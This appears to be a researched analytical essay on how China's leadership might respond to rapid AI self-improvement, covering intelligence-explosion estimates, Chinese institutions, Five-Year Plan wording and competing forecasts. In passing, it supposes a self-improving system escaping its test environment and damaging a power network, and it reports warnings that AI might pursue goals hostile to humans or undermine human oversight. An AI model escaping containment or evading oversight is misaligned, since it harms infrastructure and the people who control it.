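# Would China's leadership treat rapid AI self-improvement as a national emergency, and what would change its priorities?

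## What the question asks, and who in China would decide

The Chinese state has treated artificial intelligence as a strategic technology since 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in the field by 2030. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, trace two aims in China's AI policy since then. One is economic growth, which now mostly means spreading AI through industry, services and government under a national programme called AI Plus. The other is political control, especially over what citizens read and see. Neither aim requires China to be the first to build the world's most capable AI.

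Many AI researchers now think that AI systems could soon take over much of AI research, and that progress might then speed up abruptly. If that happened, in China or in the United States, Beijing (the top party and state leadership, not Chinese companies or scientists) would have to decide whether its present aims still made sense, and whether to treat the speedup as a national emergency and put speed first.

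### A loop that improves itself

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which in turn do better research. Part of this loop already exists in a test that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, runs on each new release. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes the test. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

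In a still hypothetical next step, the code would train the model's own successor instead of a toy model. Faster code would produce a stronger successor with the same computing power. That successor would find speedups its predecessor missed, and the cycle would start again with a more capable model.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three claims: that AI assists research, that the resulting gains make the assistance better, and that the process keeps itself going. The evidence for the first is now strong. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. But a company can still depend on its engineers for every important decision after they stop writing code, so the share of work that AI finishes with only high-level supervision is a more useful measure. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an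 Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that this share rose from 1% to 26% at Anthropic in the five months to August 2026.

An Anthropic project shows the difference between AI that helps with research and a closed loop. Researchers gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two people working for about a week had recovered 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97%, though the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. A loop that ran largely without people would also have to choose its own problems.

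A *step change* is a jump in capability so large and sudden that existing plans no longer fit. The best-known estimate of how sudden it could be comes from the GovAI paper, whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In October 2026, within days of the paper's release, Dong Jing explained its reasoning to Chinese readers on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The estimate depends on the return to research effort, *r*. Progress from extra research effort creates new research capacity, and this feedback loop speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Historical data from three subfields of AI give central estimates of *r* between about 1.2 and 1.9. If AI took over all of the research and returns stayed in that range, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

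Both of those conditions are contested. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop where participants with strong views split into two camps. One expected rapid movement towards full automation, and the other expected progress to plateau much earlier. The camps disagree about how research works, so new data may not settle the matter. But participants broadly agreed that an explosive scenario is possible, and that it could unfold inside a company with few outward signs until its effects were suddenly very large.

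There may also be no single moment when rapid self-improvement visibly begins. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the change as happening when the research system as a whole crosses a stability boundary, rather than when a model reaches some level of intelligence. Similarly, an epidemic takes off once each case causes more than one other, but nobody sees the day on which that happens. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suspect that a series of upheavals is a better picture than one great step. This matters because leaders seldom change national priorities in response to a growth rate. They are more likely to act after a *threshold event*, a single visible event that convinces them a step change has happened or is close.

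The term "AGI" is also ambiguous. In English it stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work, but the Chinese term can mean merely general-purpose AI. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises anyone who asks whether China takes AGI seriously to first define both "AGI" and "China". Her example is a Chinese community site called "Way to AGI", which has drawn more than two million visitors. By her count, three of the 129 foreign sources on its reading list deal explicitly with AGI. Much of the rest of the site teaches people to build and sell chatbots. This kind of popular enthusiasm doesn't show what the Politburo thinks.

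### Three meanings of "national emergency"

Chinese leaders have three quite different ways of treating something as urgent. They do not declare national emergencies the way the United States does. The constitution provides for a state of emergency, but they did not proclaim one even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

*Emergency response* is the legal and administrative system for handling disasters and security incidents. The Emergency Response Law covers natural disasters, accidents, public-health incidents and threats to public security. It lets officials issue warnings, set up a command structure, seal off a danger and requisition supplies. The National Emergency Response Plan, revised in 2025, lists AI among the risks to watch. These measures are meant to contain harm and restore normal conditions. For AI, an emergency response would mean disconnecting a system or suspending a service.

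*Mobilisation* is a centrally ordered concentration of money, people and computing power on one goal, ahead of other goals. Chinese officials speak of the whole-nation system (*juguo tizhi*), and their model for it is the Mao-era nuclear and satellite programme. The 2017 AI plan is sometimes taken for a modern case, but it doesn't fit the definition, because provinces competed with one another to become AI hubs and no other national goal lost priority. Singer and Sheehan describe how the plan turned an existing network of government venture funds towards AI, and they note that Chinese start-ups' share of the world's AI equity funding rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. The plan cannot account for the whole rise, since it appeared only in July 2017.

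A *security clampdown* tightens state control over companies, people and information. Between 2020 and 2022 the authorities halted the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing firm Didi just after it listed in New York. A narrower clampdown followed the success of the AI company DeepSeek in early 2025. Provincial officials reportedly began screening its potential investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff, and some employees reportedly gave up their passports because they had access to possible state secrets.

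These responses can have opposite effects on the pace of AI development. Suppose a self-improving system at a Chinese lab broke out of its test environment and damaged a power company's network. In an emergency response, officials would shut the system down. In a clampdown, they would guard the lab's secrets and restrict its staff. That would probably slow the work by cutting the lab off from capital and foreign colleagues, though it might also stop talent from leaving. In a mobilisation, they would give the lab its rivals' chips and tell it to go faster. If the breakthrough happened in California instead, Chinese officials would have no system to shut down, and they would choose mainly between mobilisation and some mixture of defence and diplomacy.

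Beijing could also combine them, for instance by running a secret national project with confined staff while restricting which AI the public may use. One could therefore infer little about speed from a report that Beijing had "declared an AI emergency" without knowing which machinery it had activated.

### Who would decide

Xi Jinping and the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven-man body at the top of the Communist Party, would decide whether to reorder national priorities. Xi is the party's general secretary, the state president and the chairman of the Central Military Commission, so the party, government and military chains of command all end with him. The Standing Committee deliberates in secret, but outsiders can study the institutions that supply it with information and options, each of which has its own reasons for caring about AI.

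The Central Science and Technology Commission is a party body that Beijing created in 2023 to direct science policy from above the ministries. The Ministry of Science and Technology is its office. The commission focuses on self-reliance, especially in chips, and would be the natural headquarters for a mobilisation. It discloses very little about its meetings. The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces and wants AI for command, reconnaissance and unmanned weapons, provided those weapons stay under the party's control. The Ministry of State Security handles both foreign intelligence and counter-espionage, so it seeks to obtain foreign secrets and protect Chinese ones. It might well be the body that told Xi of an American breakthrough, in which case it could influence how alarming the news sounded.

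The civilian regulator that AI companies deal with most often is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which began as an internet censor and now also oversees data and algorithms. It wants models that do not threaten the party's control of information, but it has been approving them faster. Companies registered 238 generative AI services with it in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Singer and Sheehan take this as a sign that officials feel increasingly able to control what the models produce.

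The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, wants growth, and it wants AI to make ordinary industries more productive. Its standing rose after 2022, when the economy faltered and the leadership began requiring officials to check new rules for their economic effects.

Singer and Sheehan see a pattern in how influence shifts among these agencies. Beijing loosens control and favours growth when it feels technologically behind, then reasserts control when it feels strong. Their clearest case is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The cyberspace regulator's draft rules of April 2023 required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, a standard no developer could meet. Scholars objected in public, Baidu and other companies lobbied in private, and the final version that July was much less strict.

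If this pattern held, China would loosen its controls after an American step change and tighten them after a Chinese one. But the pattern is based on very few cycles, and Singer and Sheehan themselves think DeepSeek disrupted it, because technological confidence returned while the economy stayed weak.

The 2023 episode also shows that ideas can reach the leadership from below. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that not all Chinese policy originates with Xi. Experts rarely contradict a settled party line, but they have considerable freedom to speak where top leaders have not made up their minds. They give many of their warnings about AI in Chinese, to purely Chinese audiences. No settled line is visible on self-improving AI, so what prominent scientists say may be evidence of the advice leaders hear, but it is not evidence of what leaders have concluded.

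### How much weight an official text carries

China's leaders deliberate in private, so most evidence about their views comes from documents, which vary greatly in authority. The table lists these in rough order, from most to least authoritative.

| Kind of text | Who stands behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | Xi himself | Address to the World AI Conference, July 2026 |
| Politburo study session | Xi, before the wider leadership | Xi's 2025 warning of unprecedented risks from AI |
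| Five-Year Plan | Party leadership and national legislature | The plan for 2026–2030 |
| Party journal | Editors of the Central Committee's journal, *Qiushi* | Article on an "intelligence explosion", November 2026 |
| Ministry document | The agencies that sign it | Generative AI rules, July 2023 |
| State-media commentary | Editors working within party guidance | Opinion pieces in *People's Daily* |

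A statement's rank does not determine its practical effect. A Five-Year Plan affects budgets and careers, while a speech to foreign guests may affect neither. China's state news agency, Xinhua (2026), reports in *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* that Xi spoke of great opportunities at the July conference, then asked how people can get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security once algorithms take part in decisions. Xinhua's paraphrase presents these as questions for "the entire international community", and they do not commit any Chinese ministry to anything.

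The order of signatures on a ministry document reflects the standing of the agencies. On the 2023 rules, the economic planners signed second, behind the cyberspace regulator and ahead of five other bodies. If the Ministry of State Security or a military organ appeared near the top of a future AI document, that would be worth noticing regardless of the document's content.

The *Qiushi* article is the hardest to interpret. It warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, relays Matt Sheehan's judgement that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on the subject. The post also gives reasons for caution: some readers may take the piece as the journal's own view, the Chinese phrase can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", and the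 article does not call for slowing down. *Qiushi* also prints Xi's speeches, which carry his authority. This article did not, so it is better evidence that the idea has become respectable inside the party than that policy has changed.

### The frontier in late 2026, and three forecasts

At the end of 2026 the most capable models came from American companies. Chinese labs made the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but they trailed the best American models by some months and had far less computing power. Neither country had fully automated AI research. Even at Anthropic, about three-quarters of the research work in August still needed more than high-level supervision. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese companies were seeking to close the gap in self-improving AI. By November the Beijing lab Zhipu, also known as Z.ai,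 wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026) reported that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie calls self-improvement a critical path to AGI but also warns of risks to human oversight. The Chinese government has not adopted these companies' goals as its own.

There are three competing forecasts of how China's leadership would respond. The mobilisation forecast is that a sudden jump in AI capability would convince Beijing that it could not accept second place, and that it would concentrate the country's chips, money and researchers on catching up or staying ahead. The continuity forecast is that Beijing would fit the change into its existing plans and still judge AI by what it does for factories, hospitals and government offices. The control forecast is that leaders would see a danger to their own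 rule as much as an opportunity, and would tighten control of Chinese labs while negotiating with Washington over limits for both sides.

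## The case that Beijing would mobilise for speed

The forecast is that China's leaders would put speed first once they believed that self-improving AI gives its owner a lead that keeps growing, even if they are not racing towards AGI now. On this argument, that belief is the only thing missing. Leaders already call AI decisive for national power, the official explanation for the country's worst defeats is backward technology, and the state can pour resources into a single project.

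### How much leaders already care

In the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) argues in detail that AGI is already a top priority for China's leadership. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a "key strategic lever" in global technological competition and a resource for "leapfrog development". In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, he urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage".

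Johnson also traces AGI through lower-level policy. The 2017 plan listed general AI models among its research targets. In 2020 Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Anhui and Shanghai later started their own AGI programmes, and in August 2025 the State Council's AI Plus document set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson calls the arrangement behind these efforts the "new national system", an updated whole-nation system in which the state builds computing centres and sets standards while companies such as Alibaba turn breakthroughs into products.

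Xi's words are good evidence that he thinks AI matters for national power. The evidence about AGI is weaker, because much of it depends on a Chinese term that can also mean general-purpose AI. For instance, Anhui's "AGI" competition offered subsidies to winning projects that settled in the province. That looks more like ordinary industrial policy than a race to build superhuman machines.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reject this objection. They told Kuo in an interview for *The Diplomat* that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese phrase. Their point is fair for scientists, who wrote many of these documents, but less convincing for the Politburo, which first used the Chinese term in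 2023. Within months, a *People's Daily* article explained that the term meant systems able to do many kinds of task.

That article comes up in a debate the newsletter ChinaTalk published in early 2025 between two invented characters, a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic". The Believer answers with more recent events. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi, wrote in February 2025 that AI was passing from "weak" to "strong" and called it a commanding height in great-power competition. DeepSeek's founder met both Xi and the premier. The Bank of China promised the AI industry a trillion yuan, about $140 billion, over five years. The Believer says China had no giant computing clusters because it lacked the chips.

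The Skeptic's best reply was that China had added perhaps a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small and often idle clusters, whereas someone who expected AGI soon would have concentrated them. Part of this reply is now out of date. *China's AI computing power breaks new ground at WAIC* (Global Times, 2026) reported in July that the supercomputer maker Sugon had shown a fully domestic cluster of 100,000 AI processors. *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (Global Times, 2026) reported in September that JD Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads had announced another of that size. But JD Cloud wants its cluster for supply chains, robots and industrial customers as well as for training large models. Chinese companies can now plan clusters on the scale a race would need, but they still have ordinary commercial reasons to build them.

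The fear of backwardness is harder to document for AI specifically. Chinese schoolbooks and leaders' speeches teach that foreign powers humiliated the country after 1840 because it had missed the industrial revolution, and a familiar slogan is that the backward get beaten. But The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* describes how China's economy then grew roughly a hundredfold in four decades, alongside a faith in science as the fastest route to development. Leaders could conclude from this growth that a country can start far behind, copy what works and catch up. Anyone forecasting mobilisation therefore has to explain why catching up later would no longer work.

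### Several routes to AGI

CSET researchers Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) write in *Wuhan's AI Development* that the United States and China are already racing to build AGI, and that China's national government shares this goal with its companies and institutes. They say American companies have put most of their money into large language models, while China funds those models alongside brain-inspired systems and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* warns that Western developers may have nothing to fall back on if language models disappoint.

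The main example is Wuhan, where the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei are deploying a large model in the city's industries. A Peking University institute is building a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of artificial people on which officials could test policies. The developers expect the AI to learn from everything the city does, so that each new use improves the system and makes it useful for more tasks. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a nationwide move in the same direction.

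This is also a self-improvement loop, though a much slower one than AI rewriting its own training code. It supports the mobilisation case in one respect, because if any of these routes suddenly began to work, the state would already have institutes and trained people on it. But a government funds several routes at once when it is unsure which will succeed, and mobilisation means choosing one. The computing power involved is also modest. Wuhan's AI computing centre had 400 petaflops in September 2024, about the same as 400 Nvidia H100 chips if the figure uses the usual 16-bit arithmetic.

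Chinese labs are also working on the software loop, usually without calling it that. Qian reports in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the company MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed Shanghai institute said its system had found more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. A government that decided to hurry would therefore have existing work to build on. But Qian doubts that it would pursue the purely software superintelligence that American labs have in mind. If Qian is right, the first orders might go to robot makers as well as AI labs.

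### Why a late convert might take greater risks

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gave a reason why catching up later might not work. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025, he said that China's government did not seem very "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI able to outdo people at nearly everything could arrive within years. Ball was glad of this, but worried about what China would do if it became convinced late. He said that the later a country starts, the more it has to sacrifice, and that a government that felt far behind might do dangerous things. He was answering a question about war between the United States and China, so he meant more than heavy spending.

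Suppose AI lets an American lab do research 25 times faster than people alone could, and a Chinese lab ten times faster. In one month, the American lab would make 25 months' worth of ordinary progress and the Chinese lab ten. The gap would grow by 15 months of ordinary progress, even though the Chinese lab was moving faster than any past lab. Waiting and copying, which served China well in high-speed rail and solar panels, would then only slow the rate at which it fell behind.

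A Chinese leader who accepted this would have few easy options left. Beijing could train researchers and build power stations over a decade if it started early, but if it waited, it would have to take chips from other users, steal what it could not build, or try to slow down whoever was ahead.

All of this depends on the lead compounding. If returns to research fall quickly enough, the gap stops growing and waiting becomes a sensible strategy again. The gap also shrinks if discoveries leak, as they usually have in AI. Ball describes how dangerous a conversion would be but does not predict that China will convert. In the same interview, Ball argued that China sees itself in a different race, over robots, sensors and cheap mass production, which suits its strengths.

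### China in the AI 2027 scenario

The most detailed account of such a shift is fictional. AI 2027 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) is a footnoted, month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive. Its passage on China, headed "China Wakes Up", begins in mid-2026.

At that point China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its best lab, the fictional DeepCent, is six months behind the American leader. The general secretary has always preferred factories to software companies. Hawks in the party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race, and his decision to commit fully sets off the events that follow.

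In the AI 2027 scenario, China's leader begins to nationalise AI research. Companies first have to share information, and over the following year the best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent, a fictional Chinese AI company. The state builds a guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power station, with a giant data centre and housing for the researchers. Almost half of China's AI computing power soon works for the collective, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone. Some party members talk about blockading or invading Taiwan.

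AI 2027 describes a scenario in which China's models lag and its intelligence agencies prepare to steal an American one. They expect to succeed only once, so they must choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one. In February 2027 they steal the leading lab's newest model. Washington retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August China has put nearly all its computing power into one project, but it is still falling behind, with AI research running at ten times normal speed compared with 25 times in America. It then seeks an arms-control treaty, but American diplomats show no interest.

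Even in this story, mobilisation does not close China's gap with its rival. It makes China more dangerous to that rival and, a few months later, more eager to bargain.

Mid-2026 has passed with no public sign of anything like this. In April, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by a forecaster who had worked on the scenario's timelines, found an unnerving number of parallels in the United States, including military contracts with AI labs and a powerful model that its maker held back, but described China as "noticeably absent".

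Events since then have mostly gone the other way. The scenario's government absorbs DeepCent, whereas the real government's chip investment fund was negotiating in May to lead a funding round for DeepSeek, according to *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), from the Emerging Technology Observatory. Large Chinese companies were also buying export-controlled Nvidia chips for themselves. In July officials described a plan to link the country's computing centres into one grid. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) calls it a decades-long project to make computing as easy to use as a light switch, which is nearly the opposite of reserving it for one lab. Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026) still gave commercial deployment as the aim in August. The closest match to the scenario's guarded campus is the report that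 DeepSeek employees had given up their passports, but it dates from early 2025, well before the supposed awakening.

A secret project could exist, but one of this size would be hard to hide. Sending four-fifths of new chips to a single site would leave every other buyer short, and moving the country's best researchers to a nuclear power station would leave gaps at companies that constantly publish research.

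The missed date matters less if what convinces Beijing is how good AI has become. In February, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, the conditions predicted for mid-2026 would arrive around the start of 2027. More importantly, the missed date is evidence only about when Beijing would be convinced. Nothing yet shows that the general secretary has changed his mind, so what Beijing would do once convinced remains untested.

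### Would Beijing give anything up?

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that Beijing would sacrifice other priorities for AI because AI is a high priority. Governments have many high priorities. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic won the debate, largely because Beijing treated AI as one important technology among many and Xi had not pooled resources for AGI, although he liked to invoke the Mao-era bomb and satellite programme.

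Solar power shows that Beijing can have a world-leading industry and an official goal, yet still protect those who would lose from rapid change. China installed 315 gigawatts of solar in one recent year, and its factories can make 1,000 gigawatts of panels annually. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the new Five-Year Plan argues that the country could race to become the first economy to run mainly on electricity, but the plan is more cautious. Laying off miners and losing the taxes that coal companies pay is politically hard, especially after the property crash.

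The comparison is limited because no rival gains a permanent advantage by installing solar panels a year earlier, so delay does China little harm. The same contributor notes that solar growth far exceeded the previous Five-Year Plan, so a cautious plan is poor evidence of what will happen.

Johnson replies that Beijing doesn't have to choose between wide use of AI and frontier research, because each strengthens the other. Wide use brings growth and public support, and frontier research brings independence from foreign technology. CSET researchers likewise argue that China pursues both at once. This describes normal times well, when a company can earn money from one model while it trains the next. It fits an emergency poorly, because China is short of chips and a chip that is training a frontier model cannot also serve a hospital. If Johnson is right that the two aims have not yet competed,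 we can't tell from the record which Beijing would put first.

A better reply is that AI is a special case and that a threat would change how leaders rank their priorities. Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. Leaders have also accepted economic losses for something they considered vital, as when they cracked down on China's technology companies after 2020. But they accepted those losses to gain control, and a crash programme would probably give a few scientists and executives more power than the party likes.

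Mobilisation could also require less sacrifice than the word suggests. Even in *AI 2027*, half of China's computing power stays outside the project at first. Beijing could let factories and hospitals keep using the existing data centres and give a frontier project first claim on new chips. AI Plus would then stop growing for a while, which would be much easier for a general secretary to order than abandoning the programme.

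## The case that Beijing would keep its focus on practical use

China's planners judge AI mainly by how widely people use it. When the State Council (2025) set out the AI Plus programme in August 2025, it gave two numerical targets for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), which should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The programme covers six fields, from science and industry to public services and foreign cooperation. The document doesn't mention AGI. It also doesn't explain how to calculate penetration, which leaves officials plenty of room to report success.

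The continuity forecast is that Beijing would use even a sudden jump in AI capabilities to advance this programme, because leaders would still want growth, jobs, self-reliance and stability.

### Half a sentence on AGI

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 carries more authority than AI Plus. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, planners promise to encourage work on agents, robots and swarms "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". An online post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, points out that this is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, and suggests that whoever wrote it did not grasp what AGI would mean.

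Another explanation is that the planners understood the idea and chose not to depend on it. Johanna Costigan argues this in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). She notes that AGI appears in the five-year plan but not in the government's 2026 work report, so officials seem to think it deserves several years of research but isn't urgent. She calls the half-sentence the closest the plan comes to AGI, but a passage on brain science also promises a "brain-inspired general intelligence system".

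The plan's targets are better evidence of Beijing's priorities than its wording. None of its 20 headline indicators measures AI capability. The closest is core digital industries' share of GDP, which the plan aims to raise from 10.5% to 12.5% by 2030. The forest cover target is binding, while growth in research spending is only an expectation. The plan lists AI first among eight frontier fields, but the list also includes nuclear fusion and deep-sea exploration.

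MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China pledged "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. The plan applies these measures, which sound like mobilisation, to chips, machine tools, instruments, basic software, materials and biomanufacturing. The list omits AI models, although its wording allows additions.

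Other contributors to the DigiChina forum give AI a larger place. Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, against six in the previous one, and Paul Triolo calls AI the organising logic of a broad industrial transformation. So Beijing sees AI as more than just another technology. But the transformation Triolo describes consists mostly of using AI in industry, science and government, which a country could make a high priority without caring much about owning the best model.

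### What the planners said in late 2026

The National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates AI Plus, restated these priorities at a press conference on 3 November 2026. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in its innovation department, said practical applications should drive technical innovation, according to Yicai's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026). The first projects would be in dangerous or exhausting work such as mining and disaster relief. Wang also said China had built more than 10,000 advanced smart factories, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

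On 1 December, Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) cited the commission's figure of more than 80% for AI penetration in key industries. China's 2027 target covers devices and agents rather than industries, so this figure doesn't show that China has already met it.

Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, told China Daily that the main obstacles to large-scale AI in manufacturing lie outside the models: factories have strict requirements for data and reliability, every production line is different, and projects cost too much. If Yang is right, a far better model in California would not give Chinese factories most of what they lack. But an AI able to do research might also learn to adapt itself to each factory, in which case the quality of the model would matter again.

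### Why officials might stay on course

Supporters of this forecast often add that ministries and local governments are judged on deployment, so they would resist losing chips and money to a frontier project. The evidence is indirect. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer describes local governments racing to build data centres to hit national performance targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them. Singer and Sheehan mention Liaoning province, which responded to AI Plus by promising an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Officials evidently pursue the targets Beijing sets, which currently concern the use of AI.

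The risk to jobs is another reason for leaders to be cautious. The Five-Year Plan aims to keep urban unemployment below 5.5%, and in its AI Plus document, the State Council tells officials to steer innovation towards areas that create work. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the government then stopped publishing the figure for a time. Rapidly improving AI could replace office workers much faster than they could find other jobs.

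The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate based much of the case on state spending. An AI "megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan spent about $300 million across dozens of small projects. When the industry ministry later funded work on AGI, it wanted data centres with just 1,024 AI chips, and it grouped AGI with the metaverse. The Bank of China's trillion yuan in funding came to $28 billion a year and also had to cover robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing. Planned spending on the American Stargate project alone was $100 billion a year.

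The Skeptic also quoted Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of the Central Science and Technology Commission, who said China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer fairly dismissed this as diplomatic talk. The spending figures are harder to dismiss, though they are from early 2025 and Chinese computing projects have since grown.

The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* likewise contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence, and calls the story of a two-country race misleading. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese companies are instead competing to get more out of each chip, to spread their open models around the world, and to put AI into cars, phones and robots. To get more out of each chip, for instance, Moonshot trained a leading model to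 run on four-bit numbers, which need much less memory than the usual formats.

Brookings attributes this approach partly to policy and partly to a shortage of chips and money. If the shortage is the main reason Chinese companies haven't followed the American approach, they would change course once they had more chips, but extra chips would make less difference if the main reason is policy.

After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. This is partial evidence that China's leaders don't expect AGI within two or three years, since a government that did would be unlikely to turn away computing power. But a government expecting a contest lasting decades might well limit imports to end its dependence on American suppliers, so the decision doesn't show that Beijing is content to stay behind.

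Staying behind has done China little harm so far, partly because a follower can learn from the leader's products. American labs have accused Chinese ones of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Brookings thinks this explains only part of China's progress. Even so, if a lab kept its self-improving models for internal use, Chinese labs couldn't distill them, and following would become harder when the gap mattered most.

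### What the swings between growth and control predict

Singer and Sheehan divide China's AI policy since 2017 into four periods and find that Beijing loosens control when it feels behind. This finding offers evidence beyond statements of intent.

| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
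| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the US or ahead in key areas | Rebound to 8.4% growth in 2021 | Crackdown on tech companies, rules for algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, property crisis | Softer rules, more help for companies |
| Since early 2025 | Confident again, after DeepSeek | Weak | Mixed |

Singer and Sheehan argue that technological confidence and economic strength moved together until 2025, which made policy fairly predictable. The first period doesn't quite fit, because leaders felt behind while the economy was growing well, yet they still left companies alone. Rules were looser when leaders felt behind, in both good and bad economic times. This suggests that an American leap in AI would also lead to looser rules, whatever the state of the economy. But this pattern rests on two cases, and in the first there were hardly any AI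 rules to loosen.

Beijing's response to ChatGPT is the closest precedent. It softened its draft rules for generative AI and put off a comprehensive AI law. The title of an article by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," reflected the mood. A month before ChatGPT's release, the United States had imposed export controls on advanced chips, which at the time seemed to threaten the survival of China's AI industry. Even then, the leadership did not merge the labs or pool their chips.

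If the cycle repeated after another American leap, China's response would fall somewhere between continuity and mobilisation. Companies would get quicker approvals and cheaper computing power, and AI Plus would continue. China would speed up because the state interfered less. It's less clear that this would hold if the leap also made leaders afraid of losing control of AI, since ChatGPT gave them little reason for that fear.

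The cycle also depends on how leaders see themselves. At the November press conference, the planning commission said that China leads the world in the speed of AI development and the scale of its use, according to People's Daily's *中国、AIの発展速度と応用規模で世界をリード* (2026). Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted by MIT FutureTech, recalls that five years earlier Chinese science officials still talked about catching up. By the planners' measure, a breakthrough inside an American lab would not change China's position, because it would not reduce the number of AI systems in Chinese factories. Leaders who rely on such figures could therefore keep believing that China was ahead for some time after it had fallen behind.

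### Could Washington start the race?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that whether Beijing keeps its focus on practical uses of AI depends partly on US restraint. They see no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They also find that neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy and technology controls used in the nuclear arms race. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

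International relations scholars call this mechanism a security dilemma. The United States speeds up because it fears China might get there first. Beijing can't tell this apart from a bid for domination, so it speeds up too, and Washington takes that as proof it was right to worry. Rendall and colleagues think such a race could end in a Chinese victory, a war, or AI that nobody controls. They want the United States to share its safety research with China, much as it told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

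They draw part of their evidence about China's intentions from the ChinaTalk debate, so their agreement with the Skeptic is not independent confirmation. Events have also put the argument to a mild test. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and in 2025 the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Chinese planners gave AGI half a sentence the following March, so American talk of a race had apparently not provoked much of a response.

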